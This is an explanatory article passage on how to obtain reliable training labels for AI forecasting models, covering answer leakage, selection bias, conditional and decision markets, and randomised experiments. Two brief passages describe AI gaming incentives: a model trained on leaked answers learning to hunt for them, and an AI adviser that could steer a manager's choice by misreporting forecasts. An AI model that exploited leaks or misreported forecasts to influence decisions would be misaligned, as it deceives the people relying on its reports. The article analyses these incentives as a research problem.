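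But the untrained model's score of 0.247 is hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Its stated probabilities were off by 0.218 on average, which adds at least 0.218², or about 0.047, to the Brier score. Correcting this alone would have lowered its score to about 0.20, so roughly two-thirds of the gain could have come from better calibration rather than better insight into events. A constant forecast would also have scored 0.179 if 23% of the questions had resolved to yes, but the comparison doesn't include one.

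The paper's four authors all work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the paper directs readers to the company's platform for generating such data. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the method looking good. It has released the trained model and dataset, so outsiders can check the results.

Mistakes by the model that looks up outcomes can teach a forecasting model to overestimate the chance of rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1–5% for a similar automatic procedure. Suppose that 2% of labels are wrong and an event has a true chance of 0.1%. Its label will then be "yes" about 2.1% of the time. A model rewarded with the logarithmic score does best by forecasting 2.1%, the probability of the label, which is about twenty times the probability of the event.

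### How the answer gets in

Answers can leak through the wording of a question, the articles a model retrieves, or the model's memory. Paleka and colleagues were mainly concerned with tests that make forecasters look better than they are. Leaks do longer-lasting damage in training, because rewarding the model for each leaked answer it finds teaches it to look for them.

The wording of a question that resolved early can give away its answer. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher can use this question in 2025 only if the answer is already known, and since she would have turned 100 in 2026, the answer must be "no". A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early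 in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. Keeping only questions whose closing date has passed, as in the Polymarket experiment, removes this clue.

Questions written from news articles are also often too specific. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a certain block of a certain street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same dataset, without giving it any news. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. (The paper's main text describes these questions as yes-or-no, the appendix as four-choice.) On balanced yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same method got 55%, against 50% for guessing.

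**Retrieval.** Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but a page can be edited without its date changing, and an old article may appear beside a list of today's headlines. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) tested these date filters on several hundred forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model had a Brier score of 0.10 when it read the leaky pages and 0.24 when it read clean ones, a difference larger than the gain from any training described so far.

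Even when the pages are truly old, search results can leak later information, because the ranking reflects which pages have since become important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which was not widely known until the pandemic.

**Memory.** A model's training data may include reports of the event. Developers usually publish a knowledge cut-off to warn users about stale answers, but they don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. Only events after the model's release are sure to be missing from it. GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023 and denied knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers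 in October were already discussing a November meeting.

Uncertainty about training cut-offs affects both projects. Qwen3's developers published no cut-off, and when the OpenForesight team asked the models for it, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. The team therefore tested only on events after April 2025, when Qwen3 was released, but accepted that Qwen3's original training data might cover some of the events used to train OpenForecaster. Turtel and colleagues report that all their training events came after the cut-off, but their test questions begin in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so its training data may include the outcomes of some of the earlier questions.

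### Why most of history can't be used

A century of newspapers could supply an almost unlimited number of labels, including labels for wars, crashes and elections, of which recent years contain only a few. However, current models have already learned most of the outcomes from their training data. If a developer asks a model who will win the American election, as if it were June 2008, it can answer "Barack Obama" with a probability of 0.99 and get nearly the full reward, regardless of the reasoning it writes down. Training on such questions strengthens recall and rewards near-certain answers, and both effects are harmful when the model has to forecast events that haven't happened yet.

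That leaves only the time between the model's cut-off and the present, minus a period held out for testing. OpenForesight's training questions cover 16 months. Newer models have later cut-offs, so a dataset loses value as developers replace the models it was made for. Paleka and colleagues found that the available period was also shrinking, because cut-offs have moved closer to release dates and new models come out more often.

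The events a model doesn't know about are those after its training cutoff, so the time since the cutoff limits how long a forecast can be and still be labeled. If the cutoff is January 2026, a developer working that October can label forecasts up to nine months ahead. An older model would allow longer forecasts, but it would probably be a worse forecaster to start with.

There are also fewer independent events than questions. The 16 months OpenForesight covers include one American presidential election, and its result influenced appointments, tariffs, court cases and foreign policy. A model that came to assume the right winner would do better on questions about all of these without becoming a better forecaster. Training can teach the model to assume the right winner, because each question's answer reveals facts that help with other questions. For example, a model that first learns who won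 the election can infer who won the primaries.

Putting the questions in chronological order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then practises only short forecasts, because by the time it reaches a question it has learned almost everything up to that date. The OpenForesight team tried both orders and found no notable difference, so the problem may be small for questions about events a few weeks ahead, but it would matter more for events five years away.

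### Attempts to get around the cut-off

Frozen archives help keep later information out of the articles a model retrieves. The OpenForesight team used monthly snapshots of news sites from Common Crawl, a public web archive, which nobody edits afterwards. The forecasting company FutureSearch went further with its BTF-2 dataset, whose 1,417 questions and accompanying saved web pages all date from before the outcomes were known. The company describes this as a guarantee against leakage. That is reasonable for the questions and pages, but it can't rule out that a model released later learned the outcomes in training.

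Using an archive still requires correct dates. Newspapers sometimes report an event long after it happened, so a question's resolution date can be too late and the answer may already be in articles the model is allowed to read. Only about 70% of the candidate questions checked for the OpenForesight test set had a resolution date within a month of the true one. The team corrected the dates for the test set but, because of the cost, not for the training questions. The model that ranks the passages can also reflect later knowledge, as Google did with Wuhan. Ranking by simple word counts would avoid this but find worse articles.

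The model's memory of past events is harder to deal with. Lee, Yang and colleagues, whose paper on training forecasters was mentioned in the discussion of prediction markets, suggest using events that models recall poorly. A developer could ask a model about thousands of minor events from before its cut-off and keep those on which it does no better than an informed person would have done at the time. Decades of local elections, company results and planning disputes could then be used as training questions. GPT-4o's denial shows the weakness of this check, since a model may fail to produce a fact when asked directly and still use it under a different prompt. A model that has forgotten an event may also still know the background. For example, a model with no memory of a particular builder going bankrupt in late 2008 still knows that a financial crisis was under way by then, which a forecaster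 that spring did not know.

The same paper also proposes training questions about invented events. A developer could have software write a fictional series of news stories about a country, stop it at some point and ask what comes next. The answer can't be in any model's training data, and the developer can generate as many wars and crashes as she needs. However, the label depends on who or what wrote the ending. If a language model wrote it, the forecaster learns which endings language models tend to write, much as the crowdworkers' stories about Alec and his blocks recorded what readers found plausible. Invented histories can help a forecaster practise reasoning consistently from given facts, but they can't correct its mistaken beliefs about the real world, such as how traffic responds to bus fares.

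The most thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text written before some early date, such as 1990. The model could then practise forecasting five or ten years ahead, using more than thirty years of real events it has not seen, including recessions, epidemics and dozens of national elections. We could also ask it about cities that abolished bus fares in those decades, since we know the outcomes and it does not.

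This approach has drawbacks too. There is much less digital text from before 1990 than developers now use, so the model would probably reason less well. All of the text would also have to be dated correctly, and a novel from 1985 can have a foreword from 2005. Paleka and colleagues note that a published cut-off may cover only the main body of training text, and that people's ratings of the model's answers, which come later, can introduce more recent knowledge. The finished forecaster would also lack any knowledge of the present. To update it, the developer would have to train it on text from the later decades, and she could no longer use a year as a source of questions once the model had trained on it. She could alternate, having the model forecast 1991, then training it on text about 1991, then having it forecast 1992, but training in order would again teach it only short forecasts.

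### What newspapers leave out

Even if all these leaks were closed and every label were accurate, the questions would still be a biased sample, because newspapers report events that happened and that somebody noticed. Imagine that 200 cities abolish bus fares and car traffic then falls sharply in 20 of them. Journalists cover 15 of those 20 cities, but only 9 of the 180 where traffic changed little. A program that writes one question per city from this coverage will produce 24 questions, and the answer to 15 of them (63%) will be "yes", although traffic fell sharply in only 10% of the 200 cities. A model trained on these questions will learn the 63% rate found among cities that made the news.

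Some projects add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way. This stops a model from doing well by always answering "yes", but the share of yeses then depends on how many altered questions the program writes, not on the 10%. Turtel and colleagues write questions before looking up the answers, which is better because a city can enter the dataset before anything newsworthy happens there. But the bias can return when a model looks up the outcomes. If no one reports on a city where traffic stayed the same, the model may find too little evidence, and the question is lost.

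The same thing happens with companies. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a firm that closes early in 2025. Someone in 2024 could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. The correct answer is zero, but hardly anyone will write an article from which a program could generate that question. A model trained on questions generated from news would therefore get too few examples of firms that quietly disappeared.

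Official statistics are less selective than news, since a traffic counter records uneventful months as well as eventful ones. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from regularly updated data on prices, temperatures and armed conflict. But such questions follow a few templates, such as whether a number will be higher on one date than on another, and they cover only what someone already measures.

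Better statistics would give the developer data on the 180 cities that the newspapers ignored, but those data would still show each city's traffic only under the fares it actually had.

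## Conditional forecasts, where only one branch is ever observed

A forecasting question can be conditional on a policy. For example, a platform can ask whether car traffic will be down 5% next December if the council abolishes bus fares. The platform usually also asks whether traffic will be down 5% if fares stay. Once the council votes, the question whose condition was met stays open until December and resolves as usual. The platform cancels the other question, so it never gets a label.

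One question resolves on what happens in cities that choose free buses, and the other on what happens in cities that choose not to, so the forecasts are of P(Y | X) and P(Y | not X). Subtracting one from the other gives the council a single number for the policy, but that number can be far from the effect of free buses even if every label is correct.

### How conditional bets work

A prediction market cancels a question by refunding the bets. Suppose a trader pays 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the council abolishes fares and traffic falls. If the council keeps the fares, she gets her 30 cents back. She can ignore that case when she decides what to pay, so the price reflects only what traders expect if the fares are abolished.

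In his slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson builds the same bet from ordinary contracts. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another pays $1 if it moves troops and a war follows. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 10 cents, traders put the probability of war, given a troop move, at 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

Unlikely conditions produce few labels. If 1,000 questions each have a condition with a 2% chance of occurring, a developer can expect about 20 labels for the branch where the condition occurs. Market prices are also a weaker substitute than usual, because few people trade on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, attributes this to the nuisance of refunds and a lack of customers. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the prediction market Manifold, adds that bets tie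 up money. A trader who can earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to correct the price in a long-running market if there is a 50% chance that the site will cancel her bet.

### A helpful policy that looks harmful

In this invented example, the labels are perfect, and weak and strong economies are equally common. Of the countries with weak economies, 80% adopt a certain policy, compared with 20% of those with strong economies. In a weak economy, the risk of recession is 0.6 without the policy and 0.5 with it. In a strong economy, the risk is 0.2 without it and 0.1 with it. The policy therefore lowers the risk by 0.1 in both kinds of economy. The table shows the expected numbers for 1,000 countries.

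| Economy | Adopt the policy | Recessions among them | Don't adopt it | Recessions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 400 | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Strong | 100 | 10 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

If all 1,000 countries adopted the policy, there would be 300 recessions, and if none did, there would be 400, so the policy lowers the average risk by 0.10. But the correct conditional forecasts are 0.42 with the policy and 0.28 without it, because most of the countries that adopt it were already in trouble.

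More labels of this kind would not help. A model that can't see the state of the economy gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 0.42 and 0.28. If it instead gave the right answers to the intervention question, 0.30 and 0.40, each would be off by 0.12 as a conditional forecast, and its expected score would be worse by 0.0144. That is about twice the improvement Halawi and colleagues got from fine-tuning, so training would push the model strongly away from the right answers.

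FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports Claude Opus 5's estimates of the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage. The estimate was 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model put the chance of a pause at 1.5%. Its reasoning was that only a severe shock could bring one about so quickly, and that the same shock would probably involve damage on that scale. It did not treat the pause as a cause of the damage. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast, but a legislator who read it as advice would vote the wrong way.

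### Choosing by market price

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to make decisions. Traders bet on what some measure of success, such as a company's share price, would be under each option, and the organisation compares the prices of the bets. He later applied the idea to government under the name futarchy, which would use markets to choose policies that meet goals set by voters.

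In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that conditional market prices mix the effect of a decision with what the decision reveals. Suppose a board chair may fire the chief executive. Traders expect a slightly better replacement, but they have also heard rumours that the chair hates the chief executive enough to damage the company to hurt him. A firing would make the rumours more believable, so the share price conditional on a firing could be lower than the price conditional on no firing, even though the firing itself would raise the company's value.

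Dynomight argues that this problem remains even if the market makes the decision, using a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy shares in each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the market closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

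Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn its type before the close. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the shares pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and its buyers get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for a share therefore has a 59% chance of gaining 10 cents and almost no risk of a loss. When Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market and promised to reveal B's type a day before the close, the price of B rose to about 90%.

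Training a model on outcomes would mislead it even more than training it on prices. In a series of such markets, the organiser would flip coin B only in those where it was certain to land heads, so every label for B would be "heads". The model would learn to forecast a 100% chance of heads when the true chance is 59%.

Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can fix this. Two traders might agree on how likely the market is to go ahead and on everything that will happen if it does, but disagree about what the option would have led to in the cases where the market cancels. Any payout rule that refunds cancelled bets gives both traders the same expected profit from the same bid, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement. The argument also applies to training, because a reward calculated only from the observed branch is the same for two models that differ only about the other branch.

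Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that the coin prices are biased but says this happens only when someone decides using information that arrived after traders set the prices. An organisation can avoid this by letting insiders trade and by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. If it doesn't know when it will want to decide, it can hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option.

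This is a good answer for an organisation that can arrange its decisions around a market, though it has to trust insiders to trade on everything they know. It doesn't help a developer who wants labels from decisions that cities and governments have already made, because the decision-makers used whatever information they had and nobody can now change the order of events.

### Comparing like with like

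For past decisions, a developer can try to account for whatever influenced the choice. If she knows which economies were weak, she can ask separate questions about weak and strong ones. The correct forecasts are 0.5 with the policy and 0.6 without it in weak economies, and 0.1 and 0.2 in strong ones. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, which is the policy's true effect. As with the councils that are hostile to cars, this works only if she has found every common cause of the choice and the outcome.

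She also has to measure the causes well. Suppose she can't observe the economy directly but has an indicator that classifies it correctly 80% of the time, while governments act on better information. Among countries whose economies it classifies as weak, the recession risk is 0.48 with the policy and 0.40 without it. Among those it classifies as strong, the risks are 0.30 and 0.22. In both groups, the policy still seems to raise the risk by about 0.08. The indicator would have to be right more than about 91% of the time for the policy to look helpful.

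AI systems could condition on many more variables than people have patience for. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see a causal forecast as basically a combination of conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, and a model could forecast the outcome for each, with and without the policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. Labels would also be scarce. With a thousand past decisions and 2,048 combinations of circumstances and policy, at least half of the forecasts would have no case to check them against.

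### Leaving some decisions to chance

Randomising the choice removes the link between it and its causes without anyone having to identify those causes. It also removes a problem that arises when forecasters influence the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports both figures, the manager hires B, cancels the market on A and pays her nothing for her correction. She does better by correcting A to 70% but pushing B below that. The manager then hires A, rewards her for improving the forecast for A, and cancels the market on B without scoring her false forecast there.

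An AI adviser rewarded only for its forecasts about the chosen option would have the same incentive. Chen and colleagues prove that, in markets like these, honest forecasting is strictly the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. In the simplest version of their solution, the manager divides each score by the probability that the option she chose had of being chosen. An option with probability d then contributes d × (score / d) to the expert's expected payment, which equals the score, so the expert no longer gains by steering the manager.

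*Replication Markets* (2020) describes such a scheme for markets on whether published studies would replicate. If each study has a 5% chance of a replication attempt, traders receive 20 times the normal payoff on the selected studies and nothing on the rest. At 1%, the multiplier would be 100. The organiser can almost always choose the best option by making the others very unlikely, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out, but Chen and colleagues show that her maximum possible loss grows without limit as those probabilities shrink.

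Randomising yields few labels. Suppose a decision maker faces 1,000 decisions like those in the recession example and leaves 5% of them to a coin. That gives 50 usable labels, about 25 with the policy and 25 without. The standard error of the difference in recession rates is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 25 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 25) ≈ 0.13,

which is larger than the effect of 0.10. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 360 randomised decisions, and at 5% that means 7,200 decisions in total.

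Randomising does more harm the better the decision maker would have chosen alone. The coin flip changes her decision in about 25 of the 50 cases. If she would always have picked the better option, each change adds 0.10 to the risk of recession. That makes 2.5 extra recessions expected in total, or one for every 20 labels. The governments in the example adopt a helpful policy only half the time, so a coin would do no worse than they do on average.

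Hanson suggests a less disruptive version in Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*. An organisation would randomly reject 5% of the changes it was about to make and would never make a change it had decided against. In the example, 25 of the 500 would-be adopters would hold back. On average, 80% of the countries in both groups have weak economies, so the difference between their expected recession rates, 52% for the 25 that hold back and 42% for the 475 that go ahead, is the policy's true effect. The standard error is 0.10, a little better than with the coin, because all 475 serve as the comparison group. The result applies only to the kind of country that would have adopted the policy.

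A reader asked Hanson whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself. In this example it would, because a market conditional on "policy not adopted" would mix the 25 random rejections with 500 countries that chose not to adopt. The recession rate in that mixture is 29%, almost the same as the misleading 28%.

Individuals can easily randomise their own decisions, but this also produces few labels. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* (niplav and Claude, 2024) reports on markets about randomised experiments that niplav planned to run on themselves. When it was written, niplav had run two of them, on vitamin D and on a method of timing work sessions. The markets' logarithmic scores were 0.33 on both, better than the 0.69 that a forecast of 0.5 would get, but two results are weak evidence about how well such markets predict in general.

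### How AI systems do on conditional questions

According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. This account is second-hand and gives no scores, model names or number of questions, so the size of the gap is unknown. AI systems have improved since then, but the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 comparison with superforecasters was on ordinary questions.

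Experts who spoke to Alexander expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually. They thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters and wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark and testing causal forecasts in the strategy game that Lee and colleagues use, which it can replay.

Some errors are visible without any outcome. Since a condition either occurs or doesn't, the plain forecast has to be a weighted average of the two conditional ones:

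P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X).

Claude Opus 5's answers about the pause imply that the chance of billion-dollar damage is 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, or about 8.8%. If the model's answer about the damage alone were 5%, at least one of its four answers would be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests models for contradictions of this general kind.

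Current systems break even simpler rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 often gave incompatible probabilities to related events, such as an event and its opposite. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced the contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. A language model without this training removed all the contradictions but made the Brier score 4% worse, so making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The method doesn't yet cover conditional probabilities. Even if it did, it wouldn't expose the problem with the recession forecasts, because 0.42 and 0.28 are consistent with the rules of probability.

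Tests of whether a model can predict the effect of an action on people are rarer still. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) reviewed 113 works and found only two that directly scored forecasts of how people responded to an action the researchers assigned. Both assigned the action at random. In one, the action was a tutoring system's next step, and the researchers tested the forecasts on held-out learner records. None of the 25 papers on language models met all the review's conditions. The reviewers found the two direct tests only in a late, targeted search, so they may have missed others.

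### Asking for the effect directly

FutureSearch sells conditional forecasts and "decision forecasts" as separate products. Its documentation page *Decision* recommends a conditional forecast when the user only observes the condition and a decision forecast when the user controls it. For example, a funder can use a decision forecast to get the probability that a laboratory will publish its study before 2028 if the grant is $0, $300,000 or $2 million.

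The company makes decision forecasts by giving its ordinary forecasting system extra instructions. The system has to forecast as if it were in the room with the decision maker shortly before the choice. It treats each option as a separate hypothetical and includes other people's reactions, such as other funders following the first one. It must not treat the choice as evidence about the world. It researches all the options together so that differences between the forecasts don't come from unrelated searches.

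FutureSearch says this works only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to undo. These conditions overlap with Hanson's advice, since a prompt decision leaves less time for new information, and a funder who shares what she knows gives the forecaster the facts that will drive her choice. FutureSearch acknowledges that the method has no theoretical basis and that it hasn't solved the example of the AI pause.

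Nobody appears to have validated the decision forecasts. FutureSearch, which sells them, describes the underlying forecaster as validated and points to its track record, but that doesn't show whether the added instructions produce correct causal answers. On that question, the company offers only its own judgement, based on the reasoning it has observed, that the method seems to work as well as a great human adviser.

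Scoring forecasts on the chosen options once their outcomes are known wouldn't reliably show how well a forecaster predicts the effects of decisions. In the recession example, a perfect decision forecaster without information about each economy would give 0.30 for countries that adopt the policy, but 42% of them would have a recession. It would look badly calibrated, while a forecaster that gave 0.42 because it mistook selection for the policy's effect would look perfect. A fair test needs cases where the option was chosen at random. Funders could provide some by drawing lots among applications they rate about equally, since they would lose little by choosing randomly.

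## Randomised experiments as a source of labels

Researchers have run tens of thousands of experiments that assigned treatments at random. Each one estimates the effect of an intervention without the selection that distorts conditional forecasts. The outcomes are already known, so a developer could collect the results and train on them immediately. But each label is an average over a group of people, and there are far fewer labels than the size of the datasets suggests.

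### What a lottery can and can't reveal

Suppose a city recruits 2,000 volunteers and gives a free bus pass to half of them, chosen by lottery. A month later, 60% of the pass holders leave their cars at home on a given day, compared with 40% of the others. Because the lottery alone decided who got a pass, other influences on car use should be about equally common in both groups, and the difference of 20 percentage points is a fair estimate of the pass's average effect among these volunteers.

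The trial doesn't supply a label for any single volunteer. The pass may have kept 20% of people out of their cars and made no difference to the rest, but the figures would be the same if, implausibly, it had kept 60% out of their cars and put the other 40% into them. So for a pass holder who left her car at home, the probability that she would otherwise have driven could be anything from one in three to certainty. A larger trial would measure the share of people who drove in each group more exactly, but it wouldn't narrow this range.

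### Observational studies as substitutes

Trials are expensive, but records of what people did without one are plentiful. Robert LaLonde tested whether such records could replace a trial in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). An American programme had offered temporary jobs to disadvantaged workers chosen by lottery. In the experiment, the programme raised men's earnings by a little under $900 a year. LaLonde then set aside the control group and compared the trainees with men from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do. The trainees earned over $15,000 less than one of these groups, mainly because the men in that group had been much better off to begin with. Statistical adjustments removed much of this gap, but the estimates varied widely with the method and the comparison group. Even estimates that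 passed the usual checks often failed to match the experimental result.

Observational studies of medicines can do much better. For the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. They selected patients who resembled those in each trial and compared people who had taken one drug with people who had taken the other. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although they made this division only after the main analysis.

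Observational labels may therefore be good enough when two options are close alternatives and the records contain most of what guided the choice. Doctors, for example, often choose between similar drugs for similar patients. But cities that abolish bus fares probably differ from other cities in more ways than anyone has recorded, so labels from them deserve less trust.

### How 210 studies became 2.9 million responses

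Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, turned a large archive of experiments into training data. The archive belongs to TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Participants in a typical study read one of several texts and then answer the same questions. One text describes Emily, who is about to start at a private university and will graduate without debt. Participants then rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to recommend that she study history.

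1. The team downloaded 443 public projects, which contained 321 different studies.
2. A language-model agent read each study's documents and listed its conditions (the versions people could be given) and its outcome questions.
3. The agent wrote a program to turn the data into text. Each training example had a participant's profile, what she had read, the question and her answer.
4. If the program failed or produced nothing, the agent tried again. It succeeded with 210 studies.

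These studies had 400,491 participants, who gave about seven answers each, or 2.9 million in total. The agent checked only that its program ran and that the output wasn't empty. A program that swapped two conditions would pass both checks. The overall spread of answers would look normal, but every effect calculated by comparing the two conditions would have the wrong sign.

Training uses the logarithmic score as its loss. For a person with profile P who saw condition c, was asked question o and answered r, this is

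−log F(r | P, c, o),

where F is the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that minimised this loss would also know the average effects, because a developer could ask it about both conditions and subtract.

However, the loss gives treatment effects very little weight. If answers follow a bell curve of known width, predicting an average that is wrong by d standard deviations adds about d²/2 to the loss. Misjudging the general level of the answers by half a standard deviation adds 0.125. A model that gets the level right but ignores a treatment effect of 0.2 standard deviations is off by 0.1 in each of two equal groups, which adds only 0.005. During training, correcting the level therefore reduces the loss 25 times as much as learning the effect.

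Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. The table gives the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers in each condition. This is roughly how far answers would have to move for the two distributions to match, as a share of the scale. Accuracy is 100% minus the average gap between a person's predicted and actual answers, also as a share of the scale.

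| Source of answers | Distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread guesses | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| The same model, asked to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

Training reduced the distance by 26%. Kolluri and colleagues report 36% in the abstract of the conference version, which doesn't match these figures. The baseline was weak, since the untrained model did no better than evenly spread guesses. Asking it to reason first achieved most of the gain without any training. Individual accuracy fell because a model can reduce its average error by always guessing near the middle of the scale, while a realistic model also has to predict extreme answers.

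The gains were larger when the model had seen other conditions from the same study. For a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, training reduced the distance on unseen conditions by 71%. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models may already be able to predict how a condition changes people's answers and mainly need to learn the usual answers to the question. However, a model that ignored the condition could also score well on this test, because most treatments shift answers only a little. Comparing predicted effects with measured ones would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

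### How many effects the dataset contains

SocSci210 contains 2.9 million responses, covering 5,998 combinations of 1,194 conditions and 1,197 outcome questions. If each question has one control condition, these responses yield about 4,800 treatment effects to use as labels. The effects come from roughly 1,000 different treatments, since each study needs one condition as its control. Many effects also share participants, so 4,800 overstates the amount of independent information.

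Each label is fairly precise. The average study has about 1,907 participants. If they split evenly between two conditions, the standard error of the effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

√(1/953.5 + 1/953.5) ≈ 0.046.

If the true effect is 0.1, such studies will usually measure an effect between 0.01 and 0.19. But the typical study in the dataset has five or six conditions, with about 335 people in each. This raises the standard error to 0.077, and about one study in ten will get the sign of the effect wrong.

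This is still much less noise than in a resolved forecasting question. For an event with a probability of 0.3, a single outcome has a variance of 0.21, while the measured effect in a two-condition study of the same kind of event has a variance of about 0.0004. Developers who train on experiments will therefore run short of different interventions long before label noise becomes their main problem.

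The training results fit this way of counting, since performance levelled off once the model had seen about 10% of the participants in the training studies. Kolluri and colleagues think larger models might have kept learning. Another possible explanation is that the model could learn little more from another thousand people answering the same question about Emily.

### Predicting experiments by prompting

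Language models can predict many experimental results without special training. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each condition, and used the difference in average answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations for a single experiment on emotions and gender of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

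A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the July 2026 Nature version of Hewitt and colleagues' study, reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. The German newspaper taz, in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, puts the overestimate at about a factor of two and adds that human forecasters made the same error. A council that needs traffic to fall by 5% could be misled by a forecast of 6% if the true figure is 3%. Halving the forecasts would correct a consistent twofold exaggeration, but other studies that Kolluri and colleagues cite found factors between 2 and 10.

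The Nature version also covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines these as very large field experiments that test many treatments at once on the same outcome. The gym experiment with 54 programmes was one of these. GPT-4's correlations were lower on the megastudies but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested GPT's predictions about behaviour in everyday settings. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, a model wrote a reversed version and a version claiming no relationship. For example, one conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, so the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that they are unrelated to it. Given a description of the experiment, GPT picked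 the true conclusion 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Random guessing is probably too easy a comparison. Journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, so a model that always rejected "no relationship" might only have to choose between two directions and would get about half right by chance. The description also included the experiment's general goal, which may hint at the expected answer. The model was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%, and it did poorly on conclusions about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The test didn't cover the size of effects, such as whether free buses cut traffic by 1% or 8%.

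### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people. A common check is whether the simulated answers look like human ones, as in the SocSci210 test, but a simulation can do well on this check and still get the effect of a treatment wrong. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 50 and 52 is off by 10 points both times but gets the effect right, because the errors cancel. One that gives 59 and 65 is closer to the human average in both conditions but triples the effect.

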